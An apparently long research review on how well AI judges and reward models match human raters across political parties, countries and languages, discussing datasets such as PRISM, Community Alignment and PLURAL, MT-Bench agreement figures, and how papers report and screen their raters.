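*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) tested models on 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one to argue for a Democratic position and one to argue for the opposing Republican position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers in each pair were equally helpful and well argued. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

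To check its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had other models grade a sample of the same answers. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. In a similar evaluation with human graders, agreement was 85%, and Anthropic concludes that models are more consistent than people.

That conclusion about consistency is reasonable, but 92% agreement is less impressive than it looks because most pairs pass. The six models' scores average about 90%. If both graders passed that share of pairs, they would agree about 81% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.57.

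Agreement between models can't show whether they share a political leaning. Anthropic doesn't describe the human graders' politics or break down their 85% agreement by party. If the graders included both liberals and conservatives, some of their disagreement could reflect real differences about what counts as even-handed. A judge that always took one side's view could be more consistent than such a group.

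The graders did disagree about some kinds of answer. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of answers in which one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, whereas Claude gave such pairs a failing grade. The choice of grader had the largest effect on Llama 4's score. Partisans might disagree about whether a vague answer to one side is unfair, especially if their side usually gets the vague answers.

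Hall argues in *AI's Political Architecture* that companies shouldn't grade themselves. A model may miss biases that it shares with the answers it grades, and the public is unlikely to trust the results. He would have a representative sample of Americans judge the answers instead. Hall acknowledges that the companies' approach is much cheaper and easier to repeat. People's perceptions are also an imperfect standard, because an accurate answer can seem slanted to people who dislike the facts, and Hall told Harrison that neutrality is "not a panacea". A sensible compromise would be to keep the AI grader but regularly check it against the judgments of raters from both parties. Anthropic has published its questions and grading instructions, so outside researchers could run these checks too.

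More recent results haven't settled the question. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from a machine-run news site, reports that Anthropic gave its Claude 5.5 models even-handedness scores of 99% in October 2026. The site could not find which grader Anthropic had used or how many prompt pairs it had tested. In the site's own test, an AI judge from another company rated two of the models as even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. Even a perfect score on 36 pairs is compatible with a true rate of about 90%, and the test did not use human raters from each party.

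## Preferences collected in many countries

An AI judge that matches American raters may match people elsewhere less well, but few studies have checked. In the direct tests so far, a judge's agreement with raters varies by country and community, though it isn't always highest with Americans. Researchers have also collected hundreds of thousands of preferences from raters around the world, but they have mostly used this data to train chatbots and reward models, and rarely to test judges country by country.

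### The same posts in five countries

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) compared how people in five English-speaking countries judged the same 1,580 English posts. Using a single language helps to separate differences in outlook from differences in language. Five raters from each country (Australia, the UK, the US, Singapore and South Africa) read a definition of hate speech and labelled every post as hateful or not. Each country's label for a post was the majority vote of its five raters.

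All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. Any two countries agreed on 78.8% on average, from 83.7% for Australia and the UK down to 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa. Even panels of five people from the same country would disagree on some posts, so the researchers drew random panels of five from all 25 ratings of each post for comparison. On average, pairs of countries agreed 2.58 standard deviations less than pairs of random panels, so nationality seems to matter.

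The site used to recruit raters is a possible confounder. The Americans came from Mechanical Turk, the Singaporeans from a site called Tictag, and everyone else from Prolific. But this can't explain the whole pattern, because British and Australian raters agreed more with the Americans than with the South Africans, even though the South Africans also came from Prolific.

The language models of the time tended to match the American, British and Australian labels better than those from the other two countries. They also had trouble predicting a particular country's labels when asked to. These models are long out of date, and about 62% of the posts came from a mainly American dataset, so the gap could differ for a current judge or for local posts.

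### Judges that seemed to side with Chinese raters

A test of six newer judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got a different result. Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Jury Duty*, asked five American and five Chinese raters to answer questions on a five-point scale about 626 AI-generated images of food, fashion and architecture. As an example of how the two countries' views differ, they say Americans tend to associate convenience-store food with low quality, while people in mainland China see it as a source of fresh, reliable meals.

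Raters from the same country agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese), but the two countries' average ratings had a correlation of −0.12, so no judge could match both groups closely. The table shows how far the judges' ratings were from each group's, in points on the five-point scale.

| Images | Average error against American raters | Average error against Chinese raters |
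|---|---|---|
| American subjects | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese subjects | 1.83 | 0.94 |
| All | 1.37 | 1.03 |

The judges' scores look closer to Chinese raters' scores overall, but much of this comes from leniency. The judges gave a 1 or 2 only 6% to 16% of the time. Even on the 213 items that Americans scored 2 or less on average, no judge gave a 1 or 2 in more than 24% of its ratings. A dummy judge that gave every image a 4 would probably also seem to agree with Chinese raters about the Chinese images.

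Lee, Sharma and colleagues argue that leniency isn't the whole explanation, because the judges still leaned towards the Chinese raters on Chinese images when told to answer as an American. Only one of the six judges crossed the midpoint between the two groups. However, even with the most effective American profile, the judges gave low scores only 22% to 27% of the time on the items Americans disliked, so leniency could still explain part of the remaining lean. Showing the judges examples of real raters' scores made the lean worse.

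The country where a judge was developed mattered much less than the image. Chinese models were closer to the Chinese raters than American models were, but only by about 0.1 points.

This is good evidence that a judge's measured agreement can depend on which country's raters it is compared with. It is much weaker evidence about Americans and Chinese people in general, because there were only five raters from each country and the researchers chose many of the items to divide the two groups.

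Agreement also varied in *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), which compared five AI judges with raters from five African communities who scored AI-written stories. No judge did consistently well across all five communities. Among AmaXhosa raters, no judge's correlation was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, though the true correlations could still be above zero. Inconsistent human ratings don't obviously explain this result, because AmaXhosa raters agreed with one another about as well as Luo and Kikuyu raters did (0.60 to 0.63, where 1 is perfect).

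### Three preference datasets

Three large datasets record which chatbot answers suit people in different countries. PRISM and Community Alignment collected choices from raters, while PLURAL used language models to turn survey responses into choices.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment | PLURAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 | 2,000 |
| Countries | 75 | 5 | 20 |
| Language | 99% English | 34% English; the rest French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi | English |
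| Prompts | Written by raters | Partly set in advance, partly written by raters | Written by language models |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 | About 500,000 |

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), researchers recruited English-speaking crowdworkers, including samples in the UK and the US matched to the census. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that uses the data, participants filled in a survey about their background and values, then wrote a prompt and rated answers from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest.

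PRISM's raters wrote their own prompts, so people in different countries didn't judge the same answers. If an AI judge agrees less with Mexican raters than with Canadian ones, the Mexicans may have different preferences, or they may have asked about subjects where the answers were harder to tell apart.

The Community Alignment dataset avoids part of this problem. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, hired raters in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling company. Each rater chose the best of four answers, first for preset prompts and then for their own. The team used a Llama model to generate 1,146 prompts in English and had professionals translate them. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure how much raters disagree about the same answers. But the preset prompts left out politics,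 health and hate speech, where people in different countries might disagree most.

No one seems to have published how well an AI judge agrees with Community Alignment's raters in each of the five countries, although the dataset has all the data needed to measure this.

### When the answers are too alike

A rater's choice can reveal a preference only if the answers differ in that respect. Suppose a grieving person wants a reply that draws on their faith. If all four answers are secular, their choice will show which secular answer they prefer, but not that they wanted a religious one.

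Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested how often this happens, using two dimensions that political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance and participation in politics.

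The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of the five countries, in samples representative by age, gender, education and region. Participants saw everyday requests, such as for a wedding toast or for advice on electronics for a five-year-old niece. For each request, they chose among four answers: two from opposite ends of a dimension, a balanced answer, and a default answer from a Llama model.

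People's choices varied widely within every country, but 21 language models answering the same requests in English almost always gave secular, self-expressive answers. Those answers matched the preferences of only 41% of people. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are well behind today's best, so the figure may be different for newer models.

The similarity matters for both testing judges and training chatbots. When the researchers sampled four answers in the ordinary way, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time. Suppose a judge always prefers the secular answer, as do 70% of raters in country A and 30% in country B (invented figures). On comparisons that include both kinds of answer, the judge's agreement with the two countries differs by 40 percentage points. If only 15% of comparisons include both kinds, and the countries agree equally with the judge on the rest, the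 overall gap is 0.15 × 40 = 6 points. A judge can therefore look almost equally good in both countries because the test includes few comparisons on which they disagree.

To remedy this, the researchers have one model write several answers together and instruct it to represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each answer makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%. In the invented example, raising the share to 60% would widen the gap from 6 points to 24.

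To check whether models could learn from the new answers, the researchers used PRISM's prompts and had a GPT-4o judge pick whichever answer better fitted a given value. Models trained on choices between ordinary answers expressed the value little better than the original models, while those trained on choices between contrasting answers beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time. The experiment shows that contrasting answers are easier to learn from, but because the same judge labelled the training data and scored the results, it doesn't show that raters would have liked the trained models more.

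Contrasting answers are better for testing whether countries disagree, but they could exaggerate how much the disagreement matters in practice. If a chatbot produces only similar answers, a judge choosing between them will rarely face the choices that divide people. Community Alignment includes one default answer in the first round of each conversation, which gives researchers a limited way to compare the two situations.

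### PLURAL's alternative

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) argue that neither PRISM nor Community Alignment represents the world well. More than 65% of PRISM's participants are white, over 40% come from the US or UK, and many are highly educated. Community Alignment covers few non-Western countries. Agarwal and colleagues count three, but only Brazil and India would usually qualify. They also object that both datasets mostly record which general-purpose answer people liked rather than the values behind the choice.

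PLURAL starts from the Integrated Values Survey, which interviewed representative samples in 92 countries, mostly face to face. The researchers then:

1. Chose 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching the country's mix of sex, age and education.
2. Kept questions about what people ought to do, and dropped those about what the world is like or what respondents do themselves.
3. Gave a language model each person's answers and demographics, and had it write a realistic request, a reply the person would prefer and a reply the person would reject.
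4. Had a model expand both replies into the style of a chatbot.

This approach includes people who would never sign up to rate chatbots, but nobody in the survey saw the replies or chose between them. Testing a judge on PLURAL would compare its choices with a language model's guesses about what each respondent would choose, which is a weaker test than a comparison with real choices.

To test the data, the researchers trained a separate Llama model for each of five countries and compared each model's answers with its country's scores in GLOBE, a study of cultural differences based on middle managers. Training on PLURAL reduced the average error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Training on Community Alignment helped moderately in India but not in Brazil, the only other country where it could be tested. GPT-5 Mini scored the answers and had also helped write PLURAL's training data, so some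 of PLURAL's advantage could come from a shared style.

People preferred the PLURAL models less decisively. Raters in India chose the PLURAL model's answer over the Community Alignment model's 62% of the time. Raters in Brazil did so 52% of the time, close to chance, and the combined result of 57% was not statistically significant. Only 72 people took part, and they saw the prompts on which the two models' automated scores differed most.

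The raters were also asked which answer was more typical of values commonly held in their country, not which they preferred. This favours a model that expresses a national average, as Agarwal and colleagues trained theirs to do. Community Alignment, by contrast, was designed to capture disagreement within countries. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a typical answer can also be a stereotype.

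### Reward models by country

Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) give the most direct figures on reward models in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*. For each of seven countries, they measured how often an older open reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave the higher score to the answer that PRISM's raters preferred. They then trained a separate version of the model on the preferences of each country's raters.

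| Raters' country | Original model | Trained on the country's raters | Trained with filtering and weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Chile | 54.5% | 60.0% | 59.9% |
| New Zealand | 56.6% | 62.6% | 62.3% |
| Australia | 59.6% | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| Canada | 60.4% | 63.6% | 66.1% |
| Israel | 63.0% | 66.0% | 67.8% |
| South Africa | 64.1% | 61.8% | 64.2% |

Chance is 50%, so the original model was nearly useless for predicting the Mexican raters' choices. It did best in South Africa and poorly in New Zealand, so its accuracy doesn't simply fall with distance from the US. The researchers treated American and British raters as the majority view and so excluded them. The table therefore can't show whether the model matched Americans better than everyone else.

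The differences between countries are also uncertain. The researchers set aside only 15% of each country's raters for testing, so a country with 60 raters would have nine test raters, each of whom would have written their own prompts.

The last column shows the team's own method, which uses the original model as a stand-in for mainstream opinion. It first drops most comparisons on which the original model already agrees with the country's raters. It then gives each remaining comparison a weight of

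min(exp((r₊ − r₋) / β), 1),

where r₊ is the original model's score for the answer the rater preferred, r₋ is its score for the rejected answer, and β controls how quickly the weight falls. With β = 1, a comparison counts for 0.61 if the original model prefers the rejected answer by half a point, but only 0.05 if it prefers it by three points.

Both steps are necessary. Filtering alone lowered average accuracy to 46.9%, below chance, probably because the model was trained mainly on cases where the country's raters disagreed with it and learned to reverse its judgments. With both steps, accuracy averaged 63.4%, compared with 62.1% for ordinary training and 58.6% for the original model. Ordinary training on the country's ratings accounts for most of this improvement, though the two-step method needed only about a third to a half of the data.

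The weighting treats strong disagreement with the original model as more likely to be a mistake or an extreme view than a real cultural difference. That may be right for careless ratings, but it means the method will learn least from a country's people when they firmly reject an answer the original model favors.

Oh and colleagues also tested their reward models on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions about global issues with answers broken down by country. Durmus and colleagues, who built it, had found that language models overrepresented opinions from Western, developed countries. Oh and colleagues surveyed their reward models much as Elle did, then checked whether the models gave higher scores to answers that were more common in a country. Here too, people may not want a chatbot to voice their own opinions.

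### Tests of cultural knowledge

A reward model can be accurate about a culture without matching its people's preferences. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark that mostly tests knowledge. It covers ten cultures, each represented by a language. For each of 8,576 prompts, the reward model has to pick the one culturally appropriate answer out of four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

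The ten best models averaged between 71.0% and 76.5%. Their average was highest in German (about 81%) and lowest in Arabic (about 68%). English was third from the bottom at about 72%, so a simple preference for English-speaking cultures probably doesn't explain the differences, though the prompts may not be equally difficult in every language. Questions about values, which came from the World Values Survey, were the hardest of the four kinds, and scores on them varied most between cultures.

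Language models wrote the right answers using accurate cultural references and the wrong answers using mismatched ones, so these scores don't measure agreement with raters in each country. Human annotators checked a sample of 200 sets for each culture. The test treats each language as one culture, so it can't distinguish Spain from Mexico or Egypt from Morocco. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that most of the models relied more on surface features, such as the language or an explicit cultural label, than on the cultural content.

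*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025), a dataset with a similar name, does contain local people's judgments. Native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese rated 31,700 answers to questions about culture on a scale from 1 to 10. The raters agreed closely, with alpha between 0.84 and 0.92 on the answers that extra raters also judged. This human ceiling is much higher than the one in DICES-350, so inconsistent ratings could not explain a judge's disagreement with these raters.

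But the main pool had only two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese raters. Their close agreement may partly reflect similar backgrounds, and two people can't show how opinion varies across the Arab world. Guo and colleagues used the ratings to train chatbots to give more culturally appropriate answers. As with Community Alignment, no one seems to have published a comparison of AI judges with each of the three groups, though the ratings would make this easy.

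### OpenAI's worldwide comparison

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared an AI judge with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person ranked four answers to prompts on sensitive subjects. GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time on average. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

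OpenAI gives only this overall figure, with no results by country. About a third of the participants lived in the US. If all participants contributed equally, the judge could have agreed with Americans 88% of the time and with everyone else 76% of the time, and the average would still be 80%. The study is therefore evidence that the judge matched this mixed pool fairly well, but it can't show whether the judge matched Americans better.

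The follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), recruited 297 new people from 31 countries. The researchers had turned the original participants' written criteria into scoring rubrics, and they tested whether the rubrics predicted which answers people would prefer. Both the original and new participants preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60% of individual comparisons. It is encouraging that the rubrics worked for people who hadn't helped write them, but the results again combine all the countries.

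The rubric scores matched the participants' combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. The difference between 60% and 75% shows that a judge can match the average of an international pool while often disagreeing with the people in it. The follow-up used several rewrites of the same popular answer, which probably made the choices harder to predict than in the first study.

### Differences between and within countries

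A country's average predicts little about an individual's preferences if people there disagree widely. On everyday prompts, Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that the two value dimensions explained little of the difference between countries, although people within each country varied a great deal. They suggest this may be because the survey behind the dimensions covers subjects such as God and abortion, whereas the prompts they tested were requests for things like travel tips and writing help.

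This can be consistent with PLURAL, where a simple statistical model could tell which of five countries a person came from 89% of the time, using only their survey answers, because many small differences can add up. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another choose a certain answer. Guessing a person's country from that one question would be right 60% of the time, while guessing from 41 independent questions like it would be right about 90% of the time. People within each country could still disagree with one another on nearly every question.

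A judge can also match some countries better than others because of who lives there. If it agrees more with graduates, it will tend to agree more with countries that have more graduates. Wightman and colleagues checked this for chat models' survey answers by reweighting the European respondents so that countries had similar demographics. Demographics didn't fully explain the differences between countries, and using country and demographics together predicted a model's match with a person much better than either alone. Developers should therefore check both, for example by comparing graduates in India with graduates in France as well as the two countries overall.

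Social scientists disagree about how much nationality matters. Wightman and colleagues cite Fischer and Schwartz, who argue that values vary much more within countries than between them, and Akaliyski and colleagues, who defend nations as powerful cultural units. How much nationality matters probably depends on what the AI judge is grading. A varied pool of raters from one country could be good enough for a judge that grades wedding toasts, but the results from Singapore and South Africa suggest that it would not be enough for one that applies a hate speech policy worldwide.

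### Language as a confounder

Raters in different countries often read different languages, and models can behave differently in each one. In the study by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, models gave mostly secular and self-expressive answers in English, French, Italian and Portuguese, but some shifted towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. An AI judge might similarly apply different standards in different languages. If it agreed less with Hindi-speaking raters, the cause could be their preferences, the judge's weaker performance in Hindi or a change in the standards it applies to Hindi text.

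The evidence that this affects judging is mixed. In *Jury Duty*, switching the prompt between English and Chinese made little difference to the judges' agreement with raters. But the judges were rating images, so there was little text to misunderstand. Guo and colleagues found that chatbots usually gave better answers about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture in the local language than in English.

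Community Alignment assigned its Indian raters to Hindi or English depending on which they knew better, so comparing the two groups is one way to separate the two effects. But the raters who knew English better probably differ from the others in education and income. A better test would randomly assign bilingual raters to one language and give the judge the same language version the rater saw.

### Can online raters stand for a country?

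Almost all of these datasets depend on raters who can read English. PRISM and OpenAI required it. Community Alignment did too, even for raters who worked in Hindi or Portuguese, because its instructions were in English. This table describes Community Alignment's raters.

| Country | Raters | Men | Aged 18 to 34 | Aged 55 or over | Finished post-secondary education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,192 | 69% | 74% | 4% | 82% |
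| Brazil | 703 | 56% | 51% | 8% | 74% |
| US | 672 | 55% | 42% | 12% | 77% |
| Italy | 531 | 56% | 48% | 9% | 75% |
| France | 505 | 50% | 45% | 8% | 77% |

The researchers tried to match the people who use generative AI in each country, rather than the whole population. They still had trouble recruiting older people, many of whom needed help by video call to use the software. They later selected a subset of 2,215 raters balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education. In India, 74% of the subset had finished post-secondary education. Zhang, Milli and colleagues warn against treating the subset as fully representative.

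Post-stratification gives more weight to ratings from underrepresented groups. This can correct for having too few older women, as long as the pool includes enough of them to reweight, but not for leaving out everyone who doesn't read English, because the pool has no ratings from them.

Leaving out people who don't speak English or have a degree probably makes countries look more alike than they are. English speakers with degrees, wherever they live, are more likely to have seen American websites and to share some of the assumptions found there. In *Jury Duty*, every rater was fluent in both cultures, and Lee, Sharma and colleagues think this reduced the gap between the American and Chinese pools. Chat models' survey answers also come closer to those of educated, well-off Europeans. If the same is true of AI judges, a judge's agreement with online raters in India would overstate its agreement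 with Indians in general. This isn't certain, because the education gap reverses on some rating tasks.

It is hard to find enough online raters in some countries. Agarwal and colleagues wanted to test their models with people in Malaysia and Zimbabwe, but Prolific had too few participants there.

Polling companies can reach a broader range of people, but they cost more. Zhang, Milli and colleagues have already commissioned a YouGov survey in which 3,000 people in each of five countries chose between the same answers in translation. They used an AI judge to label the values in models' answers, but not to predict which answer people would choose. Running several judges on the survey's 60 prompts would show how well each judge agrees with a representative sample in each country, at least for everyday requests.

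## The paid raters and experts behind published agreement figures

The studies that led developers to trust AI judges used far fewer people than a national survey does. The best-known agreement figure comes from 58 people, most of them graduate students. The preferences behind one influential early reward model came from about 40 contractors. Both groups were reasonable choices, but neither represents the general population, and many later papers include even less information about their raters.

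### MT-Bench's expert votes

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 choose the better answer in pairs from six models, then compared its choices with about 3,000 votes from 58 people. The answers were to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, including maths, coding, writing and role-play. The researchers called the raters experts because most were graduate students, and so probably more skilled than typical crowdworkers. Raters earned $20 for judging 20 questions, and most came from universities, more than ten in all. The paper doesn't give their ages, genders or nationalities.

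The table shows how often different voters agreed on the first part of each question. The researchers also voted on some of the answers.

| Who is compared | Ties left out (chance is 50%) | Ties included (chance is 33%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and an expert | 85% | 66% |
| Two experts | 81% | 63% |
| An expert and the majority of experts | 90% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and one of the researchers | 92% | 69% |
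| An expert and one of the researchers | 83% | 65% |

GPT-4 is long out of date, but the scores in the top two rows are a major source of the claim that AI judges agree with people as much as people agree with each other.

A judge that tends to side with the majority will match a random person more often than another random person does, so GPT-4's lead over the experts (85% against 81%) doesn't make it better than a person. The 90% in the third row is the most any judge could score. If two experts agree on 81% of comparisons, a judge can match both of them on those but only one of them on the rest, for an average of 81% + 19%/2 = 90.5%. GPT-4 was a little under halfway between a typical expert and this limit.

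Many of the comparisons were also easy. Five of the 15 possible pairings included LLaMA-13B, a base model. GPT-4's agreement with the experts ranged from about 70% when two models were similarly good to nearly 100% when one was much better.

The experts weren't fully independent of the judge either. They read instructions similar to GPT-4's prompt, which listed qualities such as depth, creativity and level of detail. When an expert disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation and asked whether it was reasonable. The experts thought so in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 85% agreement figure counts votes before or after any changes. If it counts the later votes, the original agreement was about 77%, though the experts' agreement with one another would probably have been lower too.

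GPT-4 agreed most with the researchers, who had written its prompt. This may be because the prompt described their own idea of a good answer. But the 92% agreement comes from only 201 votes, and agreement on the second part of the questions was 88%.

Zheng and colleagues compare GPT-4 with "human experts" in their conclusion, which fits the evidence. In the abstract, they go further and describe AI judges as a way to approximate human preferences in general. Votes on their public website, Chatbot Arena, gave similar results, which lends the broader claim some support. The 58 experts' judgments alone show only that GPT-4 often agreed with a group of mostly graduate students about these 80 questions.

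### Who taught the early reward models

A narrow pool of raters can have a larger effect with a reward model than in MT-Bench, because the raters' choices train the reward model, while MT-Bench used people's votes only to test the judge.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. It trained the reward model on ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, some written by the contractors and the rest by customers. Each prompt had four to nine answers, and ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons.

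To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons. When contractors judged the same answers, they agreed about 73% of the time, so roughly a quarter of the training labels might have been different if another contractor had judged them.

Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary survey. Based on the reported percentages, 18 gave a nationality: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one person each from seven other countries. About 53% had an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification and 37% had a master's degree.

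The table compares them with the raters for a DeepMind chatbot, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022).

| | InstructGPT (19 survey answers) | DeepMind's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality or residence | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | All UK residents |
| White | 32% | 81% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 48% |
| 65 or over | 0% | 3% |
| Women | 44% | 54% |

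Both companies trained their models on human feedback, but from very different people. OpenAI's own rater pools also varied. For an earlier project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI trained the raters itself, and they were more likely to be White and American.

These figures are weak evidence against the idea that AI judges tend to match White raters better than Black raters simply because they reproduce the views of the people who trained them. If that were so, a pool like InstructGPT's, where over half the respondents were Southeast Asian, should have produced a different pattern. The evidence is weak because nobody outside the companies knows who rated answers for later models. InstructGPT's contractors also followed detailed instructions from OpenAI's researchers, so their labels may reflect the researchers' views as well as their own.

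OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that they had aligned the model to the contractors' preferences, to their own and, through the choice of prompts, to those of OpenAI's customers. They didn't claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences, and they called the contractors "clearly not representative" of the people the models would affect.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an early preference dataset that Anthropic built with crowdworkers. The workers chatted with a model and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In a separate exercise, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply. Anthropic selected workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. This selection probably favoured fluent,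 educated writers, whatever their opinions.

OpenAssistant, whose reward model Oh and colleagues tested on raters from seven countries, relied on volunteers. According to *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), 270 of them answered a survey announced on the project's Discord server. The respondents overwhelmingly identified as male, but their education and knowledge of AI varied widely. About 40% were contributing to an open-source project for the first time. The paper acknowledges that the survey mostly reached people active on Discord, so the respondents may not resemble all the volunteers.

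### How often papers describe their raters

The InstructGPT survey covered only 19 people, but most papers provide less detail about their raters. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate longer AI-written texts. Of those papers, 29% gave no demographic information about the raters, 65% didn't name a recruitment platform, and 23% didn't give the number of raters. The median number of raters was three among papers that reported it.

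These figures are generous, because the researchers counted a paper as reporting demographics if it gave any information at all. A paper that described its raters only as "graduate students" would probably have counted. Among the papers that gave some information, 48% reported education, 27% language, 12% gender and 9% country of residence.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues found similar gaps in their larger audit of all kinds of labelling tasks. The table shows how often papers reported each detail.

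| Detail about the raters | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 22.2% | 47.0% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| National origin | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The two audits found similar rates of reporting raters' gender. In the first, 71% of papers gave some demographic information and 12% of those reported gender, which is about 8.5% of all papers. The second found 8.3%. Reporting has improved, but it started from almost nothing. The figure for education is inflated because the audit counted education as reported whenever a paper called its raters experts.

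Raters' politics appeared in only 14 of the 1,901 tasks from 2022 to 2025, which helps explain why few studies test AI judges against each party's raters separately.

Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting among papers that use human raters to check an AI judge. These papers should have the strongest reason to describe their raters, since the judge's credibility depends on theirs. At one major conference, the share of papers using both people and an AI judge to rate the same qualities rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025.

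AI companies' disclosures are patchy too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that OpenAI gives few details about its feedback, and relies on the InstructGPT survey to describe the raters. It also argues that the feedback has become much more diverse because users in 193 countries can now contribute. But availability in those countries doesn't show who gives feedback or how much weight OpenAI gives it.

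Two more recent reports, OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment study and Anthropic's 2025 report on political bias, also don't describe the people who rate answers for the companies' current reward models.

### Screening by agreement

Even a pool that starts out varied can become narrower if researchers hire only people who agree with them. OpenAI tested applicants for the InstructGPT project in four ways:

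1. They flagged sensitive text, and OpenAI measured their agreement with its researchers' labels.
2. They ranked answers by quality, and OpenAI again compared the results with its researchers' rankings.
3. They wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
4. They listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

OpenAI set rough cutoffs of 75% agreement on the first two tests and a score of 6 on the third. It could not legally hire by demographics, so it used the fourth question to cover a wide range of groups.

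A cutoff like this can greatly change the make-up of a pool. Suppose equal numbers of people from two groups apply, and each applicant must match the researchers' answers on at least 38 of 50 test questions. If people in group A agree with the researchers on 80% of such questions and people in group B on 70%, about 81% of A and 22% of B will pass. Group A then makes up 79% of the pool, up from half of the applicants. The group B members who pass will also tend to be those whose views are closest to the researchers'.

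If the researchers also write the judge's instructions, high agreement between the judge and the raters may mainly reflect the researchers' own standards.

The InstructGPT figures suggest that screening doesn't always make raters agree more. OpenAI used a screening test to select one group of contractors, then hired a second group from the same companies without the test. The unscreened raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters. The two groups may have judged different material, so the difference may not be due to screening.

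Researchers still screen people for subjective tasks. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of AI-assisted labelling, recruited crowdworkers in the US and UK who spoke English as a first language and had at least some college education. It also used four examples with very high agreement as test questions. Clear examples like these can catch inattentive workers with relatively little risk of excluding people with unusual views. A test on disputed examples would be more likely to exclude people with such views.

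Some screening is necessary because careless answers can lower a judge's measured agreement and hide real differences between groups. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people and language models decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. The researchers had to discard the work of 23 of their 41 crowdworkers, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33.

### Raters who use a language model

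A crowdworker can also paste a task into a chatbot and submit its answer. The "human" label then comes from a model that may be very similar to the AI judge.

The best figures on how often this happens concern written answers. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. Among those with more than five years' crowdsourcing experience, 60% had.

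These are shares of researchers, not of answers. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 30% to 40% of workers used language models to produce text. They also cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which 34% of participants on Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions. Nine of the 155 researchers used AI to fill in parts of this survey, which didn't forbid it.

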